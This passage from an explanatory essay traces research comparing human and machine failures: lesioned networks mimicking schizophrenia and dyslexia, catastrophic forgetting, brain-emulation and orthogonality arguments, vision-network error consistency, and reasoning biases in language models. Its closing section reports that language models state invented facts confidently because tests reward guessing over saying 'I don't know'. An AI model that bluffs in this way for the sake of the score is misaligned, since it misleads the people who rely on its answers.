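In a third model, the symptoms came from an attempted repair. Ruppin, Reggia and Horn, in *A Neural Model of Delusions and Hallucinations in Schizophrenia*, simulated the psychiatrist Janice Stevens's theory that, in schizophrenia, cells in the temporal lobe degenerate and the frontal areas that used to receive their signals grow new connections. The simulated frontal network recalled stored patterns in response to outside cues. Weakening the cues impaired recall. Stronger internal connections and more background noise restored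 it, but past a certain point the network began to recall patterns without any cue.

They then let the internal connections between units that were active together strengthen further. Over several hundred trials, uncued recall narrowed to one or two of the stored patterns, much as a patient's delusions may return to a few themes. After a few hundred more, the network collapsed into a meaningless mixture of patterns and could recall nothing. Ruppin and colleagues compared this to how hallucinations and delusions tend to fade as schizophrenia progresses. They also made testable predictions, including that post-mortem examinations of people who had recently had psychosis should show signs of new connections in the brain.

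Cohen and Servan-Schreiber (1992), in *Context, Cortex, and Dopamine*, modelled distraction, for which they had measurements from patients, and left hallucinations and delusions aside. They argued that people with schizophrenia have trouble keeping context in mind, meaning instructions or earlier events that should guide a response. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the ink colour of a printed word while ignoring the word itself, which may name another colour. In a 1960 study, conflicting words slowed healthy people by 0.41 seconds per item (from 0.57 to 0.98) and patients by 0.73 seconds (from 0.78 to 1.51). Patients also more often took "pen" to mean a writing implement in a sentence about a farmer who needed one for his cattle.

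Patients are slower at everything, so the larger delay might reflect general slowness rather than a problem of attention. Cohen and Servan-Schreiber used networks to separate the two possibilities. They built one for the Stroop task, one for ambiguous words, and one for a test in which people watch a stream of letters and respond only to a target, such as an X that follows an A. In each network, some units held the context. The researchers reduced the gain (how sharply a unit's output changes with its input) of those units alone, to represent a weaker effect of dopamine, a neuromodulator, in the prefrontal cortex. With the gain reduced, the instruction to name the ink had less influence, and the stronger habit of reading the word interfered. The same change reproduced the size of the patients' deficits in all three tasks. This mechanism is also close to Reason's account of everyday slips,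 in which a habit takes over when attention is short.

By 2011 Hoffman was working with computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin on DISCERN, a network that could learn, memorise and retell stories. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Virtual insanity* reports that they disrupted the network in several ways, each corresponding to a different theory of schizophrenia. Changing the rate at which DISCERN consolidated memories produced the closest match to patients' speech. The network began to drift from one story into another, a symptom called derailment. It also moved characters between stories and confused ordinary events with dramatic ones, and in one retelling it claimed responsibility for a Mafia-related bombing.

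This claim came from a general change to DISCERN's learning, unlike PARRY's lines about the Mafia. The change had put the narrator of one story into another. Hoffman suspected that patients' memories might become mixed up in a similar way and then harden into delusions. In the magazine, Hoffman rejected the idea that the team had driven a computer crazy, saying "we made a simulated artificial brain go crazy".

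These models do not settle what causes schizophrenia. Too many memories, too few connections, overcompensation for weak input, low gain and a wrong rate of consolidation each produced something like it. Even if every resemblance is real, the symptoms do not show which fault caused them, as McCulloch and Pitts had warned in 1943.

### Damaged networks that misread words

Reading errors are easier to compare than delusions because each word has a right answer and the wrong answers can be classified. Some people with brain injuries develop deep dyslexia, in which they may read "river" as "ocean". Nearly all of them also make visual errors, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals". This combination was puzzling because confusing meanings and confusing letters would seem to require damage in two different places.

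Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, reproduced it with a single lesion. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, describe the set-up in detail. The network learned to turn the spelling of 40 short words into their meanings. The words named animals, foods, body parts, indoor objects and outdoor objects. Each meaning was a pattern over 68 features, such as "has legs" or "made of metal", and a typical word had about 15 of them. Signals passed from 28 letter units through 40 intermediate units to the meaning units. Another 60 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and pulled an approximate meaning towards the nearest exact one, so each word's meaning became an attractor. After about a thousand rounds of training by backpropagation, the network got all 40 words right.

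Hinton and Shallice then damaged the network in different places and to different degrees, by removing units or connections or by adding random noise to the weights. They counted the output as a response only if it was close to the meaning of one word and clearly further from all the others. If the word was "cat", then "cot" was a visual error, "dog" was an error of meaning, "rat" was both, and "mug" was neither. If wrong answers were random, 36 per cent would share a letter with the right one, 18 per cent would share its category, and 6 per cent would do both.

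All three kinds of related error were more common than chance would predict wherever the network was damaged, except in the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, where it tolerated damage best. Damage near the letters caused relatively more visual errors and damage near the meanings caused relatively more errors of meaning, but even damage confined to the clean-up system caused visual errors.

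Attractors explain why. "Cat" and "cot" look alike, so they start the meaning units in similar states, but the network must end up in very different ones. Training shapes the basins of attraction so that a boundary runs between the two starting points. A lesion near the letters moves the starting point and a lesion near the meanings moves the boundary, and either can leave "cat" on the wrong side, where the network settles on "cot". Animal names have similar meanings, so their attractors lie close together, and the same small shifts can turn "cat" into "dog".

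The damaged network also kept some information about a word's meaning when it could not produce the word. When Hinton and Shallice cut all the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, the network gave the right word only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise gave no answer. In 92 per cent of the trials with no answer, its output was still closer to the right category than to any other, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. Some patients likewise cannot read a word but can say what sort of thing it means.

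Results from a single network with a vocabulary of only forty words might be peculiar to that network. One lesion, for example, spared the names of foods (75 per cent correct, against at most 34 per cent in other categories), but the effect disappeared when Hinton and Shallice retrained the network from different starting weights. The main result, the mix of errors, was more robust, and Plaut and Shallice reproduced it in networks with other layouts and in one trained by a different method, provided that attractors still operated beyond the point of damage. They also had to account for the few patients who do not fit this pattern because they make errors of meaning but hardly any visual ones.

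Support for attractors also came from people without brain damage. McLeod, Plaut and Shallice (2001) found that an attractor network made the same paradoxical pattern of errors as people trying to read degraded words, and they traced the pattern to the network's attractors. This is some evidence that the network and people compute in similar ways as well as behave similarly, but the similarity in computation is inferred from the matching errors, since the study did not observe attractors in the brain.

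Claims about what kind of damage a patient has are less secure. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, re-examined a model in which cutting connections and adding noise to the weights, meant to represent two different brain diseases, produced different naming problems. They rebuilt the model twice. In one version, as in the original, noise impaired the naming of animals more than the naming of artefacts. In the other, which used an earlier set of training items, cutting connections made artefacts harder to name than animals. The difference came from statistical properties of the items rather than the type of damage.

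In all the lesion studies, the experimenters introduced the fault themselves. Hinton and Shallice's network read perfectly until they damaged it, and DISCERN told its stories correctly until Hoffman's team changed its consolidation. Such experiments can show that a fault is enough to produce a symptom, but they give no reason to expect a working network to develop that fault by itself.

### Forgetting that people do not share

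One serious failure of this period occurred in an undamaged network. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught arithmetic to a standard backpropagation network, an experiment French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. The network first learned the 17 sums that add one to a digit from 1 to 9, in either order, until it got them all right. It then practised the 17 corresponding sums with two. Within five rounds of the new sums, its score on the old ones fell from 100 per cent to 20. After five more it was 1 per cent, and by the fifteenth round the network could not answer any of them.

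People also forget old material when they learn new material, but much more slowly. Children don't normally forget how to add one when they start learning to add two. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood had people learn pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives, such as "dax" and "regal", and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first list faded gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, and it again lost the first list abruptly.

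This catastrophic interference happens because all the network's knowledge sits in one set of weights, which is also why it can generalise to new cases and tolerate a little damage. Training on the new sums changes those weights to reduce the error on the new sums alone, without protecting what the network learned about the old ones. If the two sets are mixed during training, the weights are adjusted to reduce the error on both.

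The result counts against the simplest version of the argument from shared structure. A brain and a network may both store what they learn in the strengths of connections, yet the network forgets all at once while the brain forgets gradually. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed that the difference arises because the brain has two memory systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, stores new experiences quickly and then reinstates them in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, whose connections change only a little each time. The neocortex therefore receives new material gradually, mixed with everything else, and can absorb it without losing what it already has. The proposal also explains why people with damage to the hippocampal system lose recent memories but keep old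 ones.

Some animals may not be so well protected. French describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds into a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. The switch back was no faster than the first switch, as if nothing remained of the original training. Rats that had learned both intervals together could later change between them quickly. French notes that a simple backpropagation network would behave in almost exactly this way.

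Forgetting in networks is not always as complete as it looks. Some networks that fail on every old item relearn them much faster than they did the first time, so part of the learning must have survived, although later studies found cases where it had not. McRae and Hetherington trained networks in advance on random samples from a domain with regular structure, and the catastrophic interference disappeared because each new item was much like something the network had already learned. McCloskey and Cohen's network had no such prior training. Prior training has not removed the problem in general, though. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that deep neural networks still tend to lose what they learned earlier when developers train them on something new.

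## 2000 to 2021: arguments about brain emulations and minds unlike ours

The networks of the 1980s and 1990s were small enough for researchers to build and damage. From about 2000, philosophers and programmers argued about what a machine at least as capable as a person would be like. Nobody had one to examine, so they reasoned from premises.

### Copying a brain, flaws included

One way to get such a machine would be to copy somebody's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe how this might work. Technicians would scan a particular brain in fine detail and turn the scan into a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way. A simulation, in their terms, reproduces only outward results, as PARRY did. An emulation also reproduces the internal steps that cause those results. This gives a simple argument for human flaws in machines:

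1. People's lapses, moods and mental illnesses come from processes in the brain, which the body influences.
2. A faithful emulation reproduces those processes.
3. A faithful emulation would therefore have the same flaws.

The conclusion is almost part of what "faithful" means. If the emulation of an anxious person were never anxious, its makers would decide that the copy had failed. The argument applies only to emulations, and it leaves open whether anyone can make one. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that below some level, further detail makes no difference to behaviour, as in a computer, where the exact electric currents don't matter as long as the ones and zeros come out right. Emulation is not feasible if brains have no such level.

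The makers could emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole, as long as they had a list of its parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. They could therefore copy a depression that no psychiatrist could explain, though they could then test treatments on the copy.

How many flaws carried over would depend on how good the copy was. At the lowest level that Sandberg and Bostrom count as an emulation, the model only has to produce basic brain activity, such as wakefulness or deep sleep. A better emulation would show the full range of human behaviour and learning, presumably including absent-minded slips and words on the tip of the tongue. An emulation of an individual would keep most of that person's memories and skills, along with the person's phobias and bad habits. Because brain activity is noisy and probably chaotic, it would not make the same slips at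 the same moments as the original, and two copies of one person would soon behave differently, each as the original might have done.

Other flaws depend on the body. Hormones, nutrients, dissolved gases and possibly immune signals all affect the brain, so an emulation would need to simulate this chemistry too. Sandberg and Bostrom expected this simulation to be fairly simple compared with that of the brain itself, with 2,000 to 2,500 compounds whose levels mostly change over seconds or longer. The makers could leave out fevers and the whiskey in von Neumann's example, but they could not safely leave out everything that affects mood. Biologists knew of more than 200 neuromodulators in 2008, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought it "probably crucial" to model all their interactions, because these affect mood, consciousness, learning and perception.

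A poor copy of a brain might have disorders that the original never had. Sandberg and Bostrom expected biologists to discover about 50 more chemical transmitters, and an emulation that lacked one of them might have disturbed moods or perceptions. A scan records the brain's structure but not its activity, so the emulated person would probably not remember the period just before the scan. Without the original spinal cord, the simulated body might be paralysed for what felt like months while the brain adapted to a standard one. If the makers left out the growth of new brain cells, the emulation might work faithfully for only a few days. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also warned in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt a person's goals and values.

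Software can also be copied and restored to an earlier state, which a brain cannot. Sandberg and Bostrom, citing the economist Robin Hanson, wrote that the economic impact of copyable brains "could be immense", and Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is about a society of emulated workers. An employer could save an emulation on a morning when it is rested and cheerful, run it for eight hours, and then go back to the saved version. The worker may be tired by late afternoon but can never burn out, because every workday starts from the same saved version. It also forgets everything it learned that day. An employer who wanted experienced staff would have to let some copies continue, and their worries and fatigue could then build up as they do in people.

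An employer could also test a thousand people and copy only the one who was hardest to distract. Every worker would still have a human mind, but the workforce would be far less distractible than people in general. The copies would also share that person's blind spots, so a majority vote among them could not correct the resulting errors.

### The space of possible minds

An emulation inherits human flaws because it starts from a human brain, but an AI might start from something else. Bostrom made this case in 2012 and developed it in a 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. He argued that all human minds form a small cluster in the space of possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different only because we judge by human standards. Their brains had the same layers, cell types and chemicals. A machine's mind could lie far outside this cluster, so assuming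 that it will have human traits is anthropomorphism. People anthropomorphize even vending machines, for example by complaining that one is taking a long time to think about their hot chocolate.

Bostrom borrows an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Old science fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists had apparently treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, without asking why an alien would be attracted to her. Someone who expects a machine to get bored sorting invoices may be making the same mistake, by treating dullness as a property of the invoices.

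Aliens would have evolved, so they might well care about food and injury, but an AI need not care about either. Its only goal could be to count the grains of sand on a beach, and Bostrom thought such a machine would be easier to build than one with humanlike values and dispositions.

Yudkowsky had made the point with numbers in 2008. A trillion bits can specify up to about 2^1,000,000,000,000 different mind designs, and any one of them could disprove a claim that every mind has some trait, or prove a claim that at least one does. On this reasoning, "any mind can become depressed" is almost certainly false. But "no machine can become depressed" also covers a vast number of minds, and a faithful emulation of a depressed person would refute it. Yudkowsky warned against both kinds of generalisation.

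The size of the space of possible minds is also not enough to predict which minds engineers will build, since they do not choose at random. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but most of what people write is not. Predicting that a machine will be unlike us requires a further premise about how people make machines, such as Bostrom's claim that simple goals are easier to build.

Bostrom's main thesis is that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what it ultimately wants. Distraction and error are failures to achieve a goal, whatever it is, so a machine with a goal no human would have could still make mistakes. Bostrom also allows that an agent could be extremely intelligent without being fully rational in every domain.

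*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, later named the opposite mistake "mechanomorphism": assuming that an AI will behave like a simple machine, such as a runaway lawnmower. The page predicts that AI will work in "a new, weird way", which is compatible with both odd and familiar failures.

### Clever people who do very little

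*Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (Idle Words, 2016) is the text of a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski. Cegłowski granted that many kinds of mind are possible and that human biases come from our evolution, but he disputed Bostrom's scenario of a machine that keeps improving itself until it overpowers humanity. He argued that such a machine would have to be single-minded, unlike the clever people he knew.

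The cleverest of them, a former roommate, lay around smoking cannabis and playing World of Warcraft. This one case is enough to refute the claim that every intelligent agent will want to improve itself. It is not evidence that machines will be lazy, and it fits Bostrom's thesis that intelligence can go with almost any goal. The roommate was not obviously distracted either, because someone who wants to play a game all day and does so has not made a slip in Reason's sense.

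The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) replies that laziness is harder to specify than maximisation. Economics and AI usually describe an agent as something that maximises a quantity, and companies make money from systems that solve problems. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone will design a lazy AI on purpose, but a weaker reason to expect no laziness at all, because designers don't always get what they specify. Turing had warned that the teacher of a learning machine would often have little idea of what was going on inside it.

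Cegłowski also thought that complex minds probably have complex motives, so a machine built to make paper clips might write poems about them instead. MIRI replies that a corporation can pursue profit alone and still plan in elaborate ways. The example is awkward because a corporation consists of people whose own motives sometimes get in the way of profit. Cegłowski also suggested that intelligence might have drawbacks, and that anything much cleverer than a person might be "crippled by existential despair". Wiener had proposed a mechanism for a similar idea, the long chains of neurons that human thought requires, but Cegłowski offered his only as a possibility that nobody could exclude.

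Cegłowski's argument from childhood is stronger. Humans start out helpless and need years of contact with the world and other people, and more intelligent animals take longer to develop. The first AI would have only humans to learn from, so he concluded that it would have to learn at a human pace, perhaps for decades.

MIRI disputes the last step with some arithmetic. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has 100,000 consultations. By MIRI's estimate, about that many people deal with the UK's National Health Service (NHS) every 3.6 hours. A program trained on one year of NHS data would therefore have the equivalent of some 50,000 years of experience, and engineers could then copy it. However, a program reading records can't ask a further question and see what happens, as a doctor treating patients can. Both sides agree that the machine needs experience, but they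 differ over whether it must get that experience live, one event after another.

All these examples have a sampling problem. Humans share one brain design and one evolutionary history, so billions of people count as little more than one independent case when testing a rule about all possible minds. Other animals widen the sample only slightly, because they also evolved, and from the same ancestors. Cegłowski's own illustration of why many minds are possible shows the danger of generalizing from such a narrow sample. Before the industrial age, anyone who had seen a cheetah might have thought that nothing could go faster, but people later built motorcycles that could.

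In his talk, Cegłowski compares the study of the mind to alchemy, whose practitioners became obsessed with mercury because it is the only liquid metal. He then lists some facts about minds that may be important or may be false leads, including that all intelligent creatures sleep and dream, and that minds must play and learn before they reach their full capacity.

### Mainen and the cost of adapting

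Mainen's argument starts from a problem that learners share, so it does not need a large sample of species. At a conference at New York University, Mainen argued that a learner in a changing world must control how quickly it gives up old beliefs. On this account, the brain uses serotonin to do so, and depression can follow when the control fails. Mainen concluded that a machine facing the same problem will need a similar control, which could also fail.

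The problem is real, and a standard formula shows why. As Chalmers (2024) explains, engineers use reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, to build game-playing programs, and psychologists use it to model animals. In one common method, the learner compares the reward r it receives with the reward V it expected, then corrects its expectation by a fraction α of the difference:

V ← V + α(r − V).

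The fraction α is the learning rate. Suppose an action has always brought a reward of 1 and suddenly brings nothing. With a learning rate of 0.2, the expected reward falls to 0.11 after ten attempts. With a rate of 0.01, it is still 0.90, and every outcome still falls far short of it. This resembles Mainen's example, reported by Vice, of someone who becomes depressed after a severe injury and cannot adjust to new disabilities. According to Axios' *AI might need a therapist, too* (2018), Mainen speculated that a robot whose learning rate was too low could show signs of depression.

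A high learning rate makes the learner overreact to chance, so a signal that raised the rate after a surprise and lowered it when things were stable would be useful. Serotonin may do something like this. The Next Web's *Future AI may hallucinate and get depressed* (2018) describes experiments in which mice learned which of two paths led to water. When the researchers moved the water, the mice's serotonin response depended on whether they were surprised, not on whether they found the water. Mice normally adjusted within a couple of days, but a drug that inhibited serotonin slowed them down.

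These experiments support only part of the second step. They suggest that serotonin helps mice revise what they have learned, but they do not show that a failure of this process causes depression in people. The third step is weaker still. A machine may need to control its learning rate, but its engineers can do this in many ways and can correct a bad setting by changing a number. A wrong learning rate also does not explain hallucinations, which Mainen linked to serotonin as well.

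Researchers at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) saw something similar in actual robots, which had to find battery packs to survive. OIST's *How the serotonin system connects robots with mental health* reports that one robot, set to value only the near future, would not move towards a battery in plain sight until the researchers put it very close. Programs like this usually multiply a reward by some fraction for every step of delay. If the fraction is one half, a battery ten steps away is worth only a thousandth of one within reach, which may not justify the effort of the trip.

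To the researchers, the robot looked depressed. Its passivity came from the same learning that guided its other behaviour, unlike the moods of the Japanese robot Pepper, which sighs when "unhappy" and shows emotions on a screen on its chest (How We Get To Next, *Let's Not (Accidentally) Build Depressed Robots*). But the OIST researchers had chosen the setting themselves, much as Hinton and Shallice chose where to damage their network. That setting was different from the learning rate, so two different faults can produce something that looks like depression, and neither need involve suffering. Chivers (2018), in *Will future AIs be victims of depression?*, points out that a machine might have routines analogous to emotions and serotonin and still feel nothing.

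### McClelland and the missing source of flaws

The psychologist James McClelland, who had helped to explain why people avoid catastrophic interference, compared human and machine minds in the 2021 essay *Could the AI of our dreams ever become reality?* The essay begins with Ava, the robot in the film *Ex Machina*. McClelland suggests that we fear Ava because we know our own frailties and imagine a being with all our abilities and none of our limitations. McClelland lists strengths that machines lacked, whereas Mainen had looked for a weakness they might share with people. The essay does not predict that real AI will share our frailties.

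One missing strength is the ability to learn from being told. A person who hears a useful trick for a logic puzzle can apply it at once, but the game-playing program AlphaGo could improve only by playing millions of games. McClelland also credits much of human intelligence to culture, which supplies tools such as number systems and musical notation. This argument for schooling rests on what other people have already worked out, whereas Cegłowski's rests on how slowly young animals develop. Another missing strength is the ability to set one's own goals. The systems of the time had "no independent agency whatsoever", in McClelland's words, so they could hardly neglect goals of their own out of laziness.

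McClelland suggested in an essay that the language model GPT-3 might be able to explain itself, because it had learned from a great deal of text, including transcribed conversation, which contains explanations. Conversation also contains excuses, complaints and despair, so the same reasoning suggests that a model might produce those as well. McClelland did not draw this second conclusion, which would have identified a source of human flaws missing from the other arguments.

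The others did not predict that AI would pick up human traits from its training data either. Sandberg and Bostrom expected human traits to reach a machine through a brain scan. When Bostrom listed ways to predict an advanced AI's behaviour in 2012, he considered inheritance only from a human brain. Cegłowski saw that AI was succeeding by "pouring absolutely massive amounts of data into relatively simple neural networks", but still expected a long childhood. There were already examples of AI picking up traits from human data. The Axios article that included Mainen's speculation also mentioned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up bad behaviour from Twitter, and a deliberately "psychopathic" AI that MIT researchers had trained on Reddit comments. The article treated these as examples of bad influence and depression as a separate, more distant possibility.

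In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, a language model is closer to a simulation of people than to an emulation, because it learns from what they wrote and not from the processes in their brains. Such models also contradict Bostrom's expectation about what is easy to build, because predicting the next word is about as simple an objective as counting sand, yet a network trained to do it can talk like a person. Since a chatbot's weights stay fixed during a conversation, a low learning rate cannot cause it to write a despairing sentence there.

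A faithful brain emulation would make more mistakes after a night without sleep, whatever anyone told it. A language model, however, might write like an exhausted person because its context mentions a sleepless night, and stop doing so once someone deletes that line.

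## Since 2012: do machines make mistakes where people do?

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the leading competition for recognising objects in photographs. Within a few years, networks matched people on the competition's ordinary test pictures. Hinton and Shallice had needed to damage their network before it made any errors worth studying. Researchers could now collect thousands of errors from undamaged networks, show people the same pictures, and see whether people and networks failed on the same ones.

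### Pictures that fool networks

The first results suggested that machines and people make different mistakes. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a photograph that would make a network name the wrong object, and found changes too slight for people to notice. Researchers call a photograph altered this way an adversarial example. One made for a particular network often also causes errors in other networks trained on different photographs.

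People are harder to fool with altered pictures than vision networks are, partly because they can take their time. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures until they fooled a group of networks, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second and asked which of two categories each belonged to. The alterations, which were larger than Szegedy's, made people choose the wrong category more often. Most vision networks process a picture in a single pass from input to output, and the brief glimpse put people under a similar limit by leaving them little time for more than that.

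Robert Geirhos and colleagues suggested that networks fail on images that people can identify, given time to look, because the networks rely more on texture than on shape. In a study presented in 2019, they combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People usually answered "cat" and networks usually answered "elephant". The standard score for this test, shape bias, is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) gives an average shape bias of 96 per cent for people and 21 per cent for ResNet-50, a widely used network.

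Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the test was unfair to both networks and people. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave networks more texture to use, and it included pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the point about background texture. Removing that texture raises a network's shape bias without any change to the network.

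Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from pictures. When they smoothed away fine texture, the network ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy, so it could not have depended mainly on texture. When they cut the pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, it kept only 28 per cent, while people kept 76. The network relied on small local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel rim, that the cuts destroyed.

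The same network trained with a newer method kept 62 per cent. Much of the weakness therefore came from its training rather than its structure. CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with their captions, kept 76 per cent, as people did. A network of the same type and size trained without captions kept 64 per cent. This fits the idea that a machine becomes more like people by learning from what they write, although CLIP was also trained on far more pictures.

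### Counting shared mistakes

Two systems can use similar features, and be equally accurate, but still fail on different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of how far their failures coincide, called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two systems agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Suppose each is 80 per cent accurate. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, so the expected agreement is 68 per cent. If they agree on 76 per cent, κ is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means they always fail on the same pictures.

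In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ for two equally accurate systems as the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed agreement. In the example, a system that copied 25 per cent of its answers would agree by chance on 68 per cent of the rest, giving a total agreement of 76 per cent (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.76).

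When one system is much more accurate than the other, a low κ does not show that they find different pictures difficult, because the gap in accuracy alone limits how often they can agree. If a person gets 80 per cent of the pictures right and a network gets 50 per cent, they can both be right or both be wrong on at most 70 per cent of them. They would agree on 50 per cent by chance, so κ cannot exceed 0.4, however similar their difficulties are.

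On pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found an average κ of 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between ResNet-50 and a person. AlexNet, by then eight years old, scored 0.08 with people. They also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that its designers had modelled on the primate visual system. It scored 0.71 with ResNet-50 but only 0.07 with people, the same as ResNet-50 had, so its more brainlike structure had not made its mistakes more like people's.

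Accuracy then improved faster than error consistency. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy or blurred photographs. The best networks were more accurate than people on most of the sets, but they still failed on different pictures than people did. Training networks on more pictures often brought their errors closer to people's.

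Removing the supposed texture bias did not close the gap either. The 2023 study used the same 17 sets, on which ResNet-50 had an average κ of 0.21 with people. It also tested Imagen, which generates pictures from text, as a recogniser by checking which label best helped it to clean up a noisy copy of the picture. Imagen's shape bias was 99 per cent, above the human average, but its κ was only 0.31, well short of the agreement between people.

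Many of those distortions also occur in pictures on the web, so newer networks may have been trained on them. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six distortions that are rare everywhere, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs. On these images, the best networks equalled or beat the best of 19 people. Their κ with people still ranged from 0 to 0.4, similar to the range for older networks. Li and colleagues infer that machines now see better than people by using different strategies.

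Part of the gap may come from the measure. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports a κ of 0.13 between networks and monkeys, against 0.22 between two monkeys, and argues that differences in accuracy account for some of the low values between networks and people. Klein and colleagues also found the estimates noisy. When they calculated margins of error for the 2021 results, the difference between people and machines remained, but most of the differences between networks did not.

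In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted the distortions in the 2021 data by how difficult people found them. Under mild distortion, people tend to fail on the same pictures and often give the same wrong answer, as if something in the picture misled them. Several networks made these same mistakes nearly as often as people did. Under severe distortion, the agreement between people and older kinds of network fell almost to zero. Networks trained on both pictures and text, such as CLIP, stayed closest to people at every level of distortion, but no network agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another.

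### Reasoning errors in language models

Language models can pick up human errors more directly, since they learn from what people write. In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that the models share the human bias towards judging an argument valid when its conclusion is believable. For example, the argument "All flowers have petals, roses have petals, so roses are flowers" is invalid, although its conclusion is true.

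The researchers also gave the models a card puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the task is to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a D on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The right choices are the D and any number other than 3, but many people turn over the 3. People do much better if the rule concerns something familiar, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol, and so did the models. How strongly a model favoured an answer was also related to how long people took to respond, so the similarity went beyond the errors.

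Language models showed another human weakness and then mostly lost it. Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) tested them on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say at once that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Small models often failed to give any sensible answer. As models grew, up to the largest versions of GPT-3, they increasingly gave the tempting wrong answer. The models behind ChatGPT mostly answered correctly.

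Hagendorff's group wrote new versions of the puzzles, so the later models could not just have memorised the solutions. These models also did well when they had to answer at once, without written working. People usually avoid the error by stopping to check their first thought, but these models' first answers were already right. An error that machines share with people can therefore disappear in later models, even if people go on making it.

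Other errors follow from the task of predicting text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words, although the steps are the same. Its errors in counting letters, which Ku and colleagues describe, also came from predicting text. A person might also guess a familiar phrase halfway through decoding it, but someone who works letter by letter has no reason to fail on an unlikely one.

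McCoy's group later repeated the tests on o1, an early OpenAI model trained by reward to reason in writing before answering. This training helped it do much better than GPT-4, especially on unusual tasks, but it still did better when the correct answer was a likely sequence of words.

Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model behave like people, including their errors. They further trained Llama 3.1, an existing language model, on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' specialised models did in nearly every experiment.

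Centaur may predict people's choices well without reaching them as people do. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people manage about seven. It had learned many of the choices people make with limited memory, but its own memory did not have the same limit.

### Why models state falsehoods confidently

Language models often give an invented fact in the same tone as a true one. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech explained this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

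The first step concerns facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn to spell or add from many examples, but it cannot work out an obscure person's birthday from their name. If the date appears only once in the training text, the model has little to distinguish it from the other 364. Kalai and colleagues showed, under certain assumptions, that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

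A model could still reply that it does not know, and the second step explains why it often guesses instead. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Developers who use such scores to train and choose models end up with models that guess.

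Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, and a guess with probability p of being right scores p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 on average. That is positive only if p is above 0.75, so the best strategy is to abstain below that level.

This account covers facts a model never properly learned. Calderon and colleagues found that other errors involve facts a model has stored but fails to retrieve. Better grading could still help with these errors by rewarding a model for detecting its own uncertainty.

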